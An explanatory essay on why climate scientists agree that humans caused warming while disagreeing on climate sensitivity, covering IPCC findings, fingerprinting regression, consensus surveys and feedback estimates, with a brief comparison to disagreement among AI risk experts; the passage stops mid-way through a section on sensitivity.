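# Agreement on the cause of warming, disagreement on climate sensitivity, and what AI risk experts could take from it

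## Two questions about warming, and why AI experts look to them

Climate scientists agree that human activity has warmed the Earth. They agree much less closely on how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. These are separate questions. The first is what caused the rise in temperature that thermometers have already recorded. The second is how much warmer the planet would end up if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and the climate then had time to settle. A scientist can be nearly certain about the cause and still be unable to say whether the amount is two degrees or four, and the field has been in roughly that position for much of the past forty years.

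Governments learn about both questions mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Every five to eight years, its volunteer authors assess the published literature; the IPCC does no research of its own. They work in three groups, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The physical science group handles both the cause and the amount of warming. Several hundred scientists from 25 countries prepared and reviewed that group's first report, *Climate change* (1990). According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2021), the group's sixth report ran to about 3,000 pages and cited more than 14,000 papers, and reviewers made more than 70,000 comments on the three drafts of that assessment cycle.

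Government delegates then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, so governments as well as scientists have agreed to its wording. In *IPCC*, a comparison of the panel's summaries for the news site Carbon Brief, McSweeney (2021) gives an example from that year's session. Luxembourg's delegates proposed the word "unequivocal" to describe the human role in warming. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it, and delegates approved the sentence after Saudi Arabia obtained a small editorial change.

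### Attribution, forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Attribution means working out how much of an observed change is due to each cause. The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* distinguishes it from an earlier step, detection, which means showing that a change is highly unusual in a statistical sense, without explaining why it happened. Attributing the change requires establishing cause and effect, which includes testing rival explanations, such as a brighter sun or the climate's own slow swings.

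Scientists compare the different kinds of possible cause by their radiative forcing, which is the change each imposes on the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Added greenhouse gases have a positive forcing because they hold back heat that would otherwise escape to space. Sulphate haze from burning coal has a negative forcing because it reflects sunlight. The standard early figure for a doubling of carbon dioxide comes from *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), usually known as the Charney report after the meteorologist Jule Charney, who led the US National Academy of Sciences study group that produced it. The report gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, which the group thought was correct to within 25 per cent.

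Forcing starts the warming, which then causes other changes. A feedback is any such change that strengthens or weakens the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which adds to the warming. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so an increase in them would reduce the warming and a decrease would add to it. In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's fourth physical science report, Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2007) named water vapour as the largest feedback and clouds as the largest source of uncertainty.

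Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, so it combines the push and the responses in one number. Alley and colleagues stressed that it is not a projection. It describes only how strongly the climate reacts, while a forecast for the year 2100 also depends on how much people emit and how fast the oceans soak up heat. If a doubling exerts 4 watts per square metre and sensitivity is 3 °C, each watt per square metre eventually causes 0.75 °C of warming. That figure is a little under 0.4 °C if sensitivity is 1.5 °C, and a little over 1.1 °C if it is 4.5 °C. A 25 per cent error in the forcing is too small to produce this threefold spread, so most of it has to come from the feedbacks.

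The questions of cause and amount share this physics, so they are not wholly independent. But attribution concerns a past period for which instruments have recorded the size of the warming and its pattern across the globe. Investigators can compare that record with what each possible cause would have produced. They cannot measure sensitivity as directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, and even if it had, the oceans would take a long time to finish warming in response.

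### The wordings and the ranges, 1979 to 2021

McSweeney collected the IPCC's main sentence on human influence from each of its six assessments. The table shows those sentences beside the sensitivity estimates. It starts with the Charney report, as does the IPCC's chart of how the estimates developed.

| Report | On human causation | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | No finding that warming had begun; "incontrovertible evidence" only that the atmosphere was changing and that humans contributed | Near 3 °C, with a probable error of ±1.5 °C |
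| IPCC, 1990 | Humankind "is capable of raising the global-average annual-mean surface-air temperature" | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, best estimate 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, best estimate 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2007 | Most of the warming since mid-century "very likely" due to greenhouse gases from human activity | Likely 2 to 4.5 °C, best estimate about 3 °C |
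| IPCC, 2013 | "Extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of warming since mid-century | Likely 1.5 to 4.5 °C, no best estimate |
| IPCC, 2021 | "Unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Likely 2.5 to 4 °C, best estimate 3 °C |

In the later reports, "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" mean a probability of at least 66, 90 and 95 per cent respectively. The certainty expressed in the middle column therefore rises steadily, but the claim also changes. The 1990 sentence is about what humans could do. In 1995 the IPCC found that humans were having some influence, and from 2001 to 2013 it found that humans, or their greenhouse gases, accounted for most of the warming. The 2021 sentence is the most certain, but in one respect it claims less than the others, since "has warmed" doesn't specify by how much. (The IPCC assessed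 the human share separately.) It also uses no term from the probability scale, because the IPCC allows authors to state a key finding as plain fact.

The word "unequivocal" can also cause confusion. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out that in 2007 the IPCC applied the word to the warming itself (detection) but used weaker language for the cause (attribution). The IPCC did not call the human cause unequivocal until 2021.

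The right-hand column hardly changes for more than three decades. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013 and withdrew the best estimate, which left the range the same as Charney's after 34 years of research. The range did not narrow much until 2021, when it became half as wide. Tianjun Zhou, an IPCC author whom McSweeney quotes, called this "a major reduction in uncertainty". Although the 2013 range matches Charney's, the two may express different degrees of doubt. Alley and colleagues described the 2007 range as the first "assessed likely range" that the IPCC had been able to give, which means that earlier ranges had no comparable probability behind them.

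### The range came before the cause

The Charney group, which met for five days in July 1979 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, agreed on a range for the strength of the warming effect before anyone had shown that warming was under way. It might seem more natural for a science to establish that something is happening, then find out why, and only then work out how strong the effect is. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019), the world had if anything cooled since the middle of the century when the group met, and there was some talk in the media of a coming ice age.

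The group did not need a warming trend, because it was not trying to explain one. The White House science office had asked the Academy how reliable earlier studies of carbon dioxide and climate were. The Academy's climate board judged that a complete answer would require predicting how much fuel people would burn and how many trees they would cut over the next century. It therefore asked the group only how well science could project the consequences if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule, which is a question for physics and computer models. The more realistic models gave a warming of 2 to 3.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and none gave a negligible warming. Charney and colleagues then looked for an overlooked effect that might reduce the warming to almost nothing, and found none.

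They also expected the evidence to come late. If the middle depths of the ocean took up more heat than people had assumed, the warming would lag decades behind its cause, and people might not notice a change until a large one was already inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the climate board, warned in his foreword that a policy of waiting to see might mean waiting too long.

Eleven years later, in its 1990 report, the IPCC still thought unequivocal detection of an enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C since the late nineteenth century, which natural variability alone might have produced. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Climate Sensitivity*, the IPCC took a further 0.5 °C of warming as a possible threshold for detection and calculated that the world would cross it between 2002 and 2047. Part of that 45-year range came from uncertainty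 about climate sensitivity. With strict limits on emissions and a sensitivity at the low end, the IPCC wrote, detection with high confidence might not come until well into the twenty-first century. So uncertainty about sensitivity did affect the question of cause, at least by making it less clear when that question could be settled.

Their forecast was fairly accurate. The IPCC made its first cautious finding of a human influence in 1995, while warning that the expected signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability", and it did not reach "very likely" until 2007. By then attribution no longer depended on the choice of climate model. The IPCC (2007) described its finding as robust to the use of different models, which differ in their sensitivity.

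Agreement involved far fewer people in 1979 than in 2021. The 1979 range was the judgement of nine scientists, who had help from a handful of colleagues and reviewed a small number of model runs. The 2021 physical science report had more than 200 authors, and delegates of almost 200 countries approved its summary. The 1979 range may have lasted because the group judged well, because later authors were slow to leave a familiar number, or both. The IPCC did not have to narrow it to settle the cause of warming. Between 1979 and 2013, the human role went from undetected to extremely likely, although the range was the same at the end of that period as at the start.

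### Epistemic communities, and the question for AI

Political scientists call experts who can act together in this way an epistemic community. Peter Haas defined the term in a 1992 paper as a network of professionals whose recognised competence in a field gives them an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. He gave four criteria for such a community. The members share values that give them a reason to act. They share causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and hence about which policies might help. They have common notions of validity, meaning that they judge evidence by the same tests. And they have a common policy enterprise, a set of practical problems to which they apply their competence in the belief that doing so will make people better off.

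Agreement on magnitudes is not among the four. Two climate scientists who put sensitivity at 2 °C and 4 °C can belong to the same epistemic community if they agree on what carbon dioxide does and on which measurements would count as evidence against one of their estimates. The common policy enterprise fits climate science less well, because the IPCC's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

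Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, which is a more basic disagreement than one over a factor of two or three. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has dismissed such fears. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach given levels of performance can also differ by decades or even centuries, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

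The OECD essay opens with the meetings at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 that led to the founding of the IPCC, then considers what could play the same role for AI. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, from United Nations University, also draws the parallel, likening the IPCC to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the United Nations launched in 2025. But the OECD essay also identifies a weakness in the comparison. Climate scientists have large datasets and complex models for predicting outcomes, whereas AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. In Haas's terms, this is a weakness in the shared notions of validity. The essay suggests that consensus might start from something as simple as "agreeing on what we don't know".

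The Charney group did that in 1979, but its members already knew a good deal. They could leave wide uncertainty in the feedbacks because they all accepted the forcing of 4 watts and all meant the same thing by a doubling of carbon dioxide. It is an open question whether AI experts have a similar shared basis. They would need a set of claims that Hinton and LeCun would both sign, and a quantity for which both would be willing to give a range.

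## How warming was attributed to humans without settling climate sensitivity

By 2007 the IPCC could attribute most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases without first deciding which climate models had the right sensitivity, because of a statistical technique called fingerprinting. Different causes leave different patterns of temperature change across the globe and over decades. Greenhouse gases warm the high latitudes most, and the warming speeds up as the gases accumulate. Large volcanic eruptions cause brief dips. Sulphate haze cools the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, more than the southern. Climate scientists use models to predict the shape of each pattern, then use the temperature record to estimate its size.

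### From patterns to a regression

The German climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann published the basic idea in 1979. In the mid-1990s, Benjamin Santer and colleagues calculated how closely the observed pattern of change correlated with the pattern predicted by models, and whether the correlation was rising. But correlation compares the shapes of two patterns and not their sizes, so it would still be perfect if every place had warmed by a tenth as much as a model predicted. In 1996, Gabriele Hegerl and colleagues applied Hasselmann's method, which also estimates a pattern's size, to observed temperatures. A year later they used it to compare possible causes.

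Allen and Tett (1999) then showed, in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, that the "optimal" methods were all forms of linear regression, a standard way of explaining one set of numbers as a weighted sum of others. Climate scientists could therefore use the checks that statisticians had already developed for regressions.

In *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming*, Jones, Stott and Mitchell (2016) carried out a typical analysis using 15 climate models and the temperature record for 1906 to 2005. They averaged the observations over ten-year periods and smoothed out any feature smaller than 5,000 km. They also removed model data from places where the observations had gaps, so that both datasets covered the same areas.

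Next they needed the pattern of change that each cause produces. Modelling groups had run each model through the twentieth century with all the known causes of change, with greenhouse gases alone, and with only natural causes (the sun and volcanoes). Averaging several runs of the same kind removes much of the model's random weather. Jones and colleagues subtracted the greenhouse and natural runs from the runs with all causes to get the pattern for the remaining human causes, which are mainly aerosols (fine particles such as sulphate haze).

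They also needed to know how far temperatures drift with no outside cause. Climate scientists estimate this with control runs, in which a model simulates centuries of climate while solar output, volcanic activity and greenhouse gas levels stay constant. Jones and colleagues combined 250 years of control runs from each of 23 models.

The regression then puts these pieces together:

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + ε

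Here y is the observed record, each xᵢ is the pattern a model predicts for one cause, and ε is natural variability. Each βᵢ is a scaling factor, the number by which xᵢ has to be multiplied to fit the observations. If β is 1, the model's response is the right size, and if β is 0.5, it is twice as strong as the real one.

The method is "optimal" because it gives less weight to places and periods where natural variability is large. With a single pattern, and noise that is independent from place to place, Allen and Tett's formula is:

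β = Σ(xⱼyⱼ/σⱼ²) / Σ(xⱼ²/σⱼ²)

The sums are over places, and σⱼ is the typical size of natural variability in place j. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model predicts 1 °C of warming in the tropics and 2 °C in the Arctic, while thermometers show 0.8 °C and 2.6 °C. If natural variability is 0.2 °C in the tropics and 0.8 °C in the Arctic, β is 0.9. Without the weights it would be 1.2, because the large but unreliable Arctic figure would have the most influence on the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the weighted estimate is about 0.55 to 1.25.

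If this interval lies wholly above zero, analysts say they have detected the influence of that cause. If it also contains 1, the observed change is consistent with the model's prediction, and Li and Li (2025), in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution*, treat this as sufficient statistical evidence for attribution. The made-up example passes both tests.

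The patterns contain some error because modellers can do only a limited number of runs. Allen and Tett allowed for this error in their uncertainty ranges but did not remove the bias it causes, which pushes β towards zero. Jones and colleagues used a later version, total least squares, which allows for noise in both the patterns and the observations.

### Why a model with the wrong sensitivity can give the right answer

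Suppose two models predict the same pattern of human-caused warming, but the less sensitive one simulates 0.8 °C of warming to date and the more sensitive one simulates 1.6 °C. An analyst who fits each model to the same observations finds a scaling factor of about 1.34 for the first and 0.67 for the second. Multiplying each model's simulated warming by its scaling factor gives about 1.07 °C in both cases. The models therefore give the same estimate of how much warming people have caused, even though they disagree about sensitivity by a factor of two.

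This works because a more sensitive model tends to warm more everywhere, which changes the size of the pattern much more than its shape. Real models fit this description only roughly, but the results of Jones and colleagues show the effect clearly. Their 15 models, simulating all the known causes, produced warming trends from 0.29 to 1.17 °C per century, a fourfold spread, compared with an observed trend of 0.65 °C. After scaling, the human-caused trend was 0.40 to 0.59 °C per century for the lowest model and 0.64 to 0.77 °C for the highest.

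An analyst cannot easily infer sensitivity from the scaling factor. A model may need scaling down because it is too sensitive, but also because its modellers assumed too strong a forcing or because its oceans take up heat too slowly. Allen and Tett did derive a sensitivity range of 1.2 to 3.4 °C from their results. This required two assumptions that they had not needed to detect the greenhouse influence: that the model had the timing of the response right, and that feedbacks did not change as the world warmed. Even with these assumptions, they thought the upper end might be up to 25 per cent too low.

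Early studies required the interval for β to contain 1. According to Jones and colleagues, many scientists now think this unnecessary, as long as known uncertainties can explain the discrepancy. Only three of the 15 models had a scaling factor consistent with 1 for the combined human influence, but a model twice as sensitive as the real climate should have a β of about 0.5. Rejecting the human cause because β differs from 1 would confuse an error about the amount of warming with an error about its cause. The looser rule makes the other checks more important, such as whether different models agree after scaling and whether any rival cause fits the record.

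### What the method still assumes

Scaling can correct a pattern that is too strong or too weak overall, but not one with the wrong shape. If a model puts too much of its warming in the Arctic and too little in the tropics, no single multiplier will fit both. Three of the 15 models failed a check for this kind of mismatch when Jones and colleagues fitted human and natural influences together. The regression also assumes that the combined effect of different causes is the sum of their separate effects.

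The other large assumption is that the models simulate natural variability realistically. If a model's climate varies too little on its own, an ordinary fluctuation in the real climate will look like the effect of an outside cause. Allen and Tett thought models were likely to underestimate variability on small spatial scales, and that optimisation makes this problem worse because it gives the most weight to whatever appears least noisy. They proposed using only the large-scale features that models simulate adequately, and then checking what remains after the fitted patterns are subtracted from the observations. This remainder should look like the variability in a control run. If it is much larger, the stated uncertainty is unreliable.

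Allen and Tett acknowledged that the test can miss one kind of error. If the model gets a natural fluctuation wrong, and the fluctuation's pattern is identical to the one that humans are supposed to cause, the regression will count it as human influence and the remainder will look normal. No statistical analysis of a single record could reveal the mistake. Allen and Tett wrote that proving every alternative has been ruled out is "a logical impossibility", and agreed with Hasselmann that physical arguments have to narrow the alternatives to a short list.

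The known natural causes on that list are the sun and volcanoes. Jones and colleagues could not explain the record from those alone using any of the models. Either the analysis did not detect the natural pattern, or what it left unexplained was inconsistent with natural variability. There is also direct evidence about the forcing. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC has very high confidence that changes in natural forcing since pre-industrial times are negligible compared with human-caused changes. The remaining possibility is an unknown internal swing of the climate, which would need to be large, last for decades and resemble the greenhouse pattern.

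Li and Li point to a more technical weakness in many published confidence intervals, which are too narrow. To weight the data properly, an analyst has to know how natural variability in each place and period relates to that in every other. This means estimating N(N + 1)/2 quantities for a record with N values, or 5,050 for a record with 100. Analysts often have at most a few hundred control runs to estimate them from. The usual methods don't account for enough of the resulting error, so intervals labelled 95 per cent contain the true value less than 95 per cent of the time.

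This criticism matters more for findings about individual human causes, which have much less room for error, than for estimates of the total human-caused trend. Using the average of all their models, Jones and colleagues estimated that trend at 0.57 to 0.73 °C per century. The interval would have to be about eight times as wide to reach zero, although it leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the patterns.

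### Why greenhouse gases and aerosols are harder to separate

People have added both greenhouse gases and aerosols to the air, largely by burning the same fuels. The opposite effects of the gases and aerosols on temperature have grown over much of the same period. A net warming of 1.1 °C could be 1.2 °C of warming from greenhouse gases minus 0.1 °C of cooling from aerosols, or 1.8 °C minus 0.7 °C. Thermometers measure the net change, so a regression can separate the two effects only by using differences in where and when they occurred.

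Those differences are small, and they vary between models. Jones and colleagues compared the greenhouse pattern in each pair of models and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.97, so the patterns were fairly similar. For the other human causes, the correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.87, so some pairs had very different patterns. One reason is that four of the models left out the effect of aerosols on clouds. By 2000, the forcing from these other causes was between −0.46 and 0.10 watts per square metre in those four models, and between −2.11 and −0.58 in the rest.

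When the researchers tried to estimate the greenhouse, other human and natural influences separately, they detected greenhouse warming with only eight of the 15 models. The lowest estimate was 0.36 to 0.82 °C per century and the highest, from a different model, was 1.32 to 4.22 °C. The models disagreed more after scaling than before it. The researchers also tested the method by treating each simulation from one model as if it were the real world and using the other models to work out the causes of its warming, which were already known. Only three of the 15 models detected the greenhouse influence more than 80 per cent of the time.

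Jones and colleagues got much better results when they combined all the human causes into one pattern, detecting human influence with every model and finding totals that agreed well. But the amounts of warming and cooling behind those totals differed widely. One model's total included greenhouse warming of about 0.6 to 0.8 °C per century, while another's included 1.8 to 3.0 °C, with correspondingly more cooling to cancel it. They therefore worried that the agreement might be partly an artefact. When they tried a third grouping, with greenhouse gases in one pattern and everything else in the other, they detected greenhouse warming with all 15 models. The average of the models gave greenhouse warming of 0.87 to 1.22 °C per century, offset by 0.22 to 0.54 °C of cooling from everything else.

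In its 2013 report, the IPCC found it extremely likely that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. It supported this finding with fingerprinting results for the combined human influence, which it described as "much more robustly constrained" than the results for individual human influences. In the same report, it withdrew its best estimate of climate sensitivity. These decisions are compatible because the finding about cause needed only the net human effect, while estimating sensitivity from the same record requires knowing how much greenhouse warming aerosols have offset.

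### Evidence from the upper air and the oceans

Temperatures higher in the atmosphere also provide evidence. Allen and Tett tested their method on weather balloon measurements, comparing 1961–80 with 1986–95 and leaving out years affected by volcanic eruptions. The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, had warmed, while the stratosphere above it had cooled. A brighter sun should warm both, whereas extra carbon dioxide holds heat in the lower atmosphere but helps the stratosphere radiate heat to space. Allen and Tett detected the greenhouse influence with high confidence, although the combined effect of sulphates and ozone loss was less clear.

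Stratospheric cooling, sometimes presented as a simple signature of carbon dioxide, is also caused by ozone loss. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, and industrial chemicals have destroyed some of it. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC gave a probability of at least 95 per cent that ozone loss was the main driver of cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s. People therefore caused that cooling, but mostly through ozone-destroying chemicals rather than carbon dioxide. The IPCC judged greenhouse gases very likely to be the main driver of warming in the troposphere since 1979, where "main driver" means that they caused more than half of it.

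Ocean measurements help rule out another explanation, that the surface warmed because the sea released stored heat, since the sea would then have lost heat. The IPCC considers it virtually certain (a probability of at least 99 per cent) that the upper 700 metres of the ocean have warmed since the 1970s, and extremely likely that human influence was the main driver. Balloon, ocean and surface measurements come from different instruments, so an instrument error in one would not carry over to the others. Their interpretation is less independent, because scientists use many of the same climate models for all three.

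### How much of the warming people have caused

In its 2021 summary, the IPCC estimated that humans caused 1.07 °C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The observed warming was 1.06 °C, so people caused all of it on the best estimate and about three-quarters of it at the low end of the range. The high end can exceed the observed warming because natural influences may have cooled the planet slightly. The IPCC estimated that the sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by between −0.1 and 0.1 °C, and that natural variation within the climate changed it by between −0.2 and 0.2 °C.

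*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updated these estimates using the IPCC's methods. The table gives its figures in °C above the 1850–1900 average, with "very likely" ranges for observed warming and "likely" ranges for the contributions.

| | 2010–2019 (IPCC, 2021) | 2016–2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.17) | 1.26 (1.13 to 1.36) | 1.39 (1.26 to 1.52) |
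| All human causes | 1.07 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.37 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Greenhouse gases | 1.40 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.52 (1.1 to 2.0) | 1.63 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Other human causes, mainly aerosols | −0.32 (−0.8 to 0.0) | −0.28 (−0.8 to 0.1) | −0.26 (−0.8 to 0.2) |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.03 (−0.1 to 0.1) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.04 (−0.1 to 0.2) |

The IPCC published only ranges for the last three rows. Forster and colleagues calculated the best estimates for them afterwards.

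The range for warming from all human causes in 2016–2025 is 0.5 °C wide, while the range for greenhouse gases alone is 0.9 °C wide. The total is less uncertain than this one part because high estimates of greenhouse warming go with high estimates of aerosol cooling, so the errors largely cancel when added. On the best estimate, greenhouse gases alone would already have warmed the world by 1.5 °C, but aerosols have offset some of this.

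These figures average the results of three methods. Two of them, one a modern form of fingerprinting, combine observations with model simulations in different ways. The third, the Global Warming Index, uses observed temperatures and estimates of forcing. Forster and colleagues set the range wide enough to include the 5th to 95th percentiles of all three methods, but call it only "likely", which leaves some room for errors the methods share.

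Repeating the calculation for 2010–2019 with newer data gave 1.07 °C again. But in 2018 the IPCC estimated human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0 °C, and current methods and data give 1.12 °C for the same year. This modest change does not affect the finding about cause, but it shows that even the well-constrained total depends on the choice of method.

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C, and will reach 1.5 °C around 2030. Fingerprinting gives a higher rate than the other methods, which they attribute to the limited number of model runs leaving some natural variability in what should be a purely human-caused signal.

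The IPCC's 2021 summary presents the fingerprinting results alongside a second estimate, which calculates the warming that the forcing from each substance should have produced. Only the second estimate requires a value for climate sensitivity, so the fingerprinting estimate of the human contribution would remain valid if the assessed sensitivity turned out to be wrong.

### How researchers measured agreement

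How many scientists accept that humans caused the warming is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. To estimate how many do, some researchers rated the abstracts of published papers, as in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (historian of science Naomi Oreskes, 2004), *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming* (John Cook and colleagues, 2013) and *Greater than 99% consensus* (Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry, 2021). Others surveyed Earth scientists, as in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 2009) and its follow-up, *Consensus revisited* (Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021).

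| Study | What they examined | Proposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 abstracts from 1993–2003 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is likely due to greenhouse gases | 75% accepted it, explicitly or by implication; 25% took no position; none rejected it |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Replies from 3,146 of 10,257 Earth scientists | Human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures | 82% of all respondents agreed, and 75 of 77 active climate specialists |
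| Cook and colleagues, 2013 | 11,944 abstracts from 1991–2011 | Humans are causing global warming | 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position agreed |
| Lynas and colleagues, 2021 | Random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 | Humans are causing contemporary climate change | Four papers were sceptical |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | Replies from 2,780 Earth scientists | The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 91% of all respondents agreed, and 98.7% of 153 climate experts |

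The 97 per cent figure from Cook and colleagues became the best known and the most disputed. It means that 97 per cent of the abstracts that stated or implied a view accepted human-caused warming, not that 97 per cent of all climate papers did. *Beyond counting climate consensus*, by Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, quotes the economist Richard Tol's breakdown of the full sample: 33 per cent agreement, 66 per cent no position and 1 per cent disagreement.

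The measured level of agreement depends on how raters classify papers that don't explicitly state a cause of warming. Oreskes assumed that a paper about cutting emissions or about the effects of warming implicitly accepted the human cause. When Cook and colleagues applied their own stricter rules to 894 papers from her search, the share that accepted it fell from 75 to 28 per cent, and the other 72 per cent took no position. Neither team found a paper that rejected it, so the difference comes from how the raters read the abstracts and is not evidence of hidden opponents.

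An abstract that states no position on the cause of warming is not good evidence of doubt, because scientists seldom use abstracts to restate what their readers already accept. Cook and colleagues tested this by asking authors to rate their own papers in full. About 1,200 responded, and they rated only about 35 per cent of the papers as taking no position. Of the papers that did take one, 97.2 per cent accepted the human cause. The authors who replied may not have been typical, but their answers suggest that many of the abstracts that stated no position belonged to papers that took the human cause for granted.

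Lynas and colleagues found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000, which is good evidence that almost no one publishes research rejecting the human cause of warming. But it does not show that more than 99 per cent of papers affirm that cause, because most papers in such a sample contain no statement about it either way. Counting papers also gives more weight to scientists who publish a lot.

Surveys avoid the problem of abstracts that state no position, because everyone who replies has to answer the question. But fewer than a third of the scientists whom Doran and Zimmerman invited took part, and about a quarter of those whom Myers and colleagues invited. The percentages would be off if scientists with a particular view were keener to respond. The often-quoted 97 per cent from Doran and Zimmerman's 2009 survey is also based on the answers of only 77 people. Still, agreement rose with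 expertise in both surveys. If acceptance of the human cause were mainly a fashion among people who had not looked closely at the evidence, one would expect the specialists to be more doubtful than their colleagues.

The propositions also differ in strength. A scientist who thought that people had caused a third of the warming could have agreed in 2009 that human activity was "a significant contributing factor", but not in 2021 that it was the main cause. Cook and colleagues counted any abstract that stated or implied that humans were causing warming, and only 64 of the 11,944 said explicitly that humans had caused more than half. Pearce and colleagues note that President Obama added the word "dangerous" when he tweeted the result, although the study had not tested whether warming was dangerous.

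Pearce and colleagues think that such counts distract from more important arguments about policy, but they do not dispute that scientists who study attribution agree that humans are the cause. They point out that agreement in small communities like this one does not extend to every part of climate science, and give climate sensitivity as an example. None of the five studies covered sensitivity, so a high percentage in any of them is compatible with wide disagreement about how much more warming to expect.

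## Why the range for climate sensitivity stayed wide

Climate sensitivity is a fraction. The top is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The bottom is the strength of the net feedback, which here means the extra energy the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. A warmer planet radiates more, so the temperature rises until the extra outflow cancels the forcing, and then it stops. With F for the forcing and λ for the strength of the net feedback:

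ECS = F / λ

(Many papers count λ as negative, because the energy is a loss to the planet, and put a minus sign in front of the fraction.)

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 report, puts the forcing F at 3.93 watts per square metre. It puts the feedback λ at 1.16 watts per square metre per °C, based on studies of the physical processes involved. Dividing F by λ gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. The range for F extends only 12 per cent either side of the central value, but the range for λ extends 56 per cent, from 0.51 to 1.81. With F held at 3.93, sensitivity is 2.2 °C if λ is 1.81 and 7.7 °C if λ is 0.51.

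Clouds account for most of this spread. The central estimate is that changes in clouds reduce λ by 0.42, but the effect could range from a reduction of 0.94 to an increase of 0.10. If every other feedback had its central value, uncertainty about clouds alone would allow a sensitivity from 2.3 to 6.1 °C.

### How the Charney group reached 1.5 to 4.5 °C

Charney and colleagues did the same division in 1979. They calculated that without feedbacks the planet sheds about 4 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 1 °C. Water vapour roughly halves that outflow, which raises the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which lowered λ to about 1.7 and raised the warming to 2.4 °C. The group thought 1.7 could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, which gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5 °C, with the likely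 value already much closer to the bottom than to the top.

Instead, they based their published range mainly on five climate simulations from two American groups. Syukuro Manabe's group, at a US government laboratory in Princeton, had run three, and James Hansen's group at NASA had run two. Only one had appeared in print. The others came from a manuscript, a research proposal and personal communication.

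For a doubling of CO2, Manabe's simulations warmed by about 3, 3 and 2 °C, and Hansen's by 3.5 and 3.9 °C. The Charney group found that Hansen's model had too much snow and ice, and that it let tropical storm clouds carry moisture too high because it left out the mixing of dry air into them. Manabe's models tended to err the other way. The group therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's results as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's runs as an upper bound. They subtracted only 0.5 °C from the lower bound because they had found no evidence of a strong cooling effect from low and middle clouds, but added 1 °C to the upper bound because they understood high clouds less well. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

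A simpler version of the story has circulated since. Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005), in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?*, wrote that Charney had one model that gave 2 °C and another that gave 4 °C, and added half a degree at each end. This produces the same range but leaves out the group's judgement that the upper end was less secure than the lower. Schmidt and Rahmstorf were right that the range had a weak basis, but a second National Academies panel in 1982 found no new results that required a substantial revision.

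Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University quoted by Skeptical Science, thinks the Charney group greatly underestimated its own uncertainty. If so, the range should have been wider in 1979, and its constant width afterwards hid real progress. Scientists were learning more about the climate and about how much the first estimate had left out.

### Why a symmetric error produces a long upper tail

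There is also a mathematical reason why the upper end is hard to pin down. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, set it out using a second form of the same equation:

ECS = 1.2 / (1 − f)

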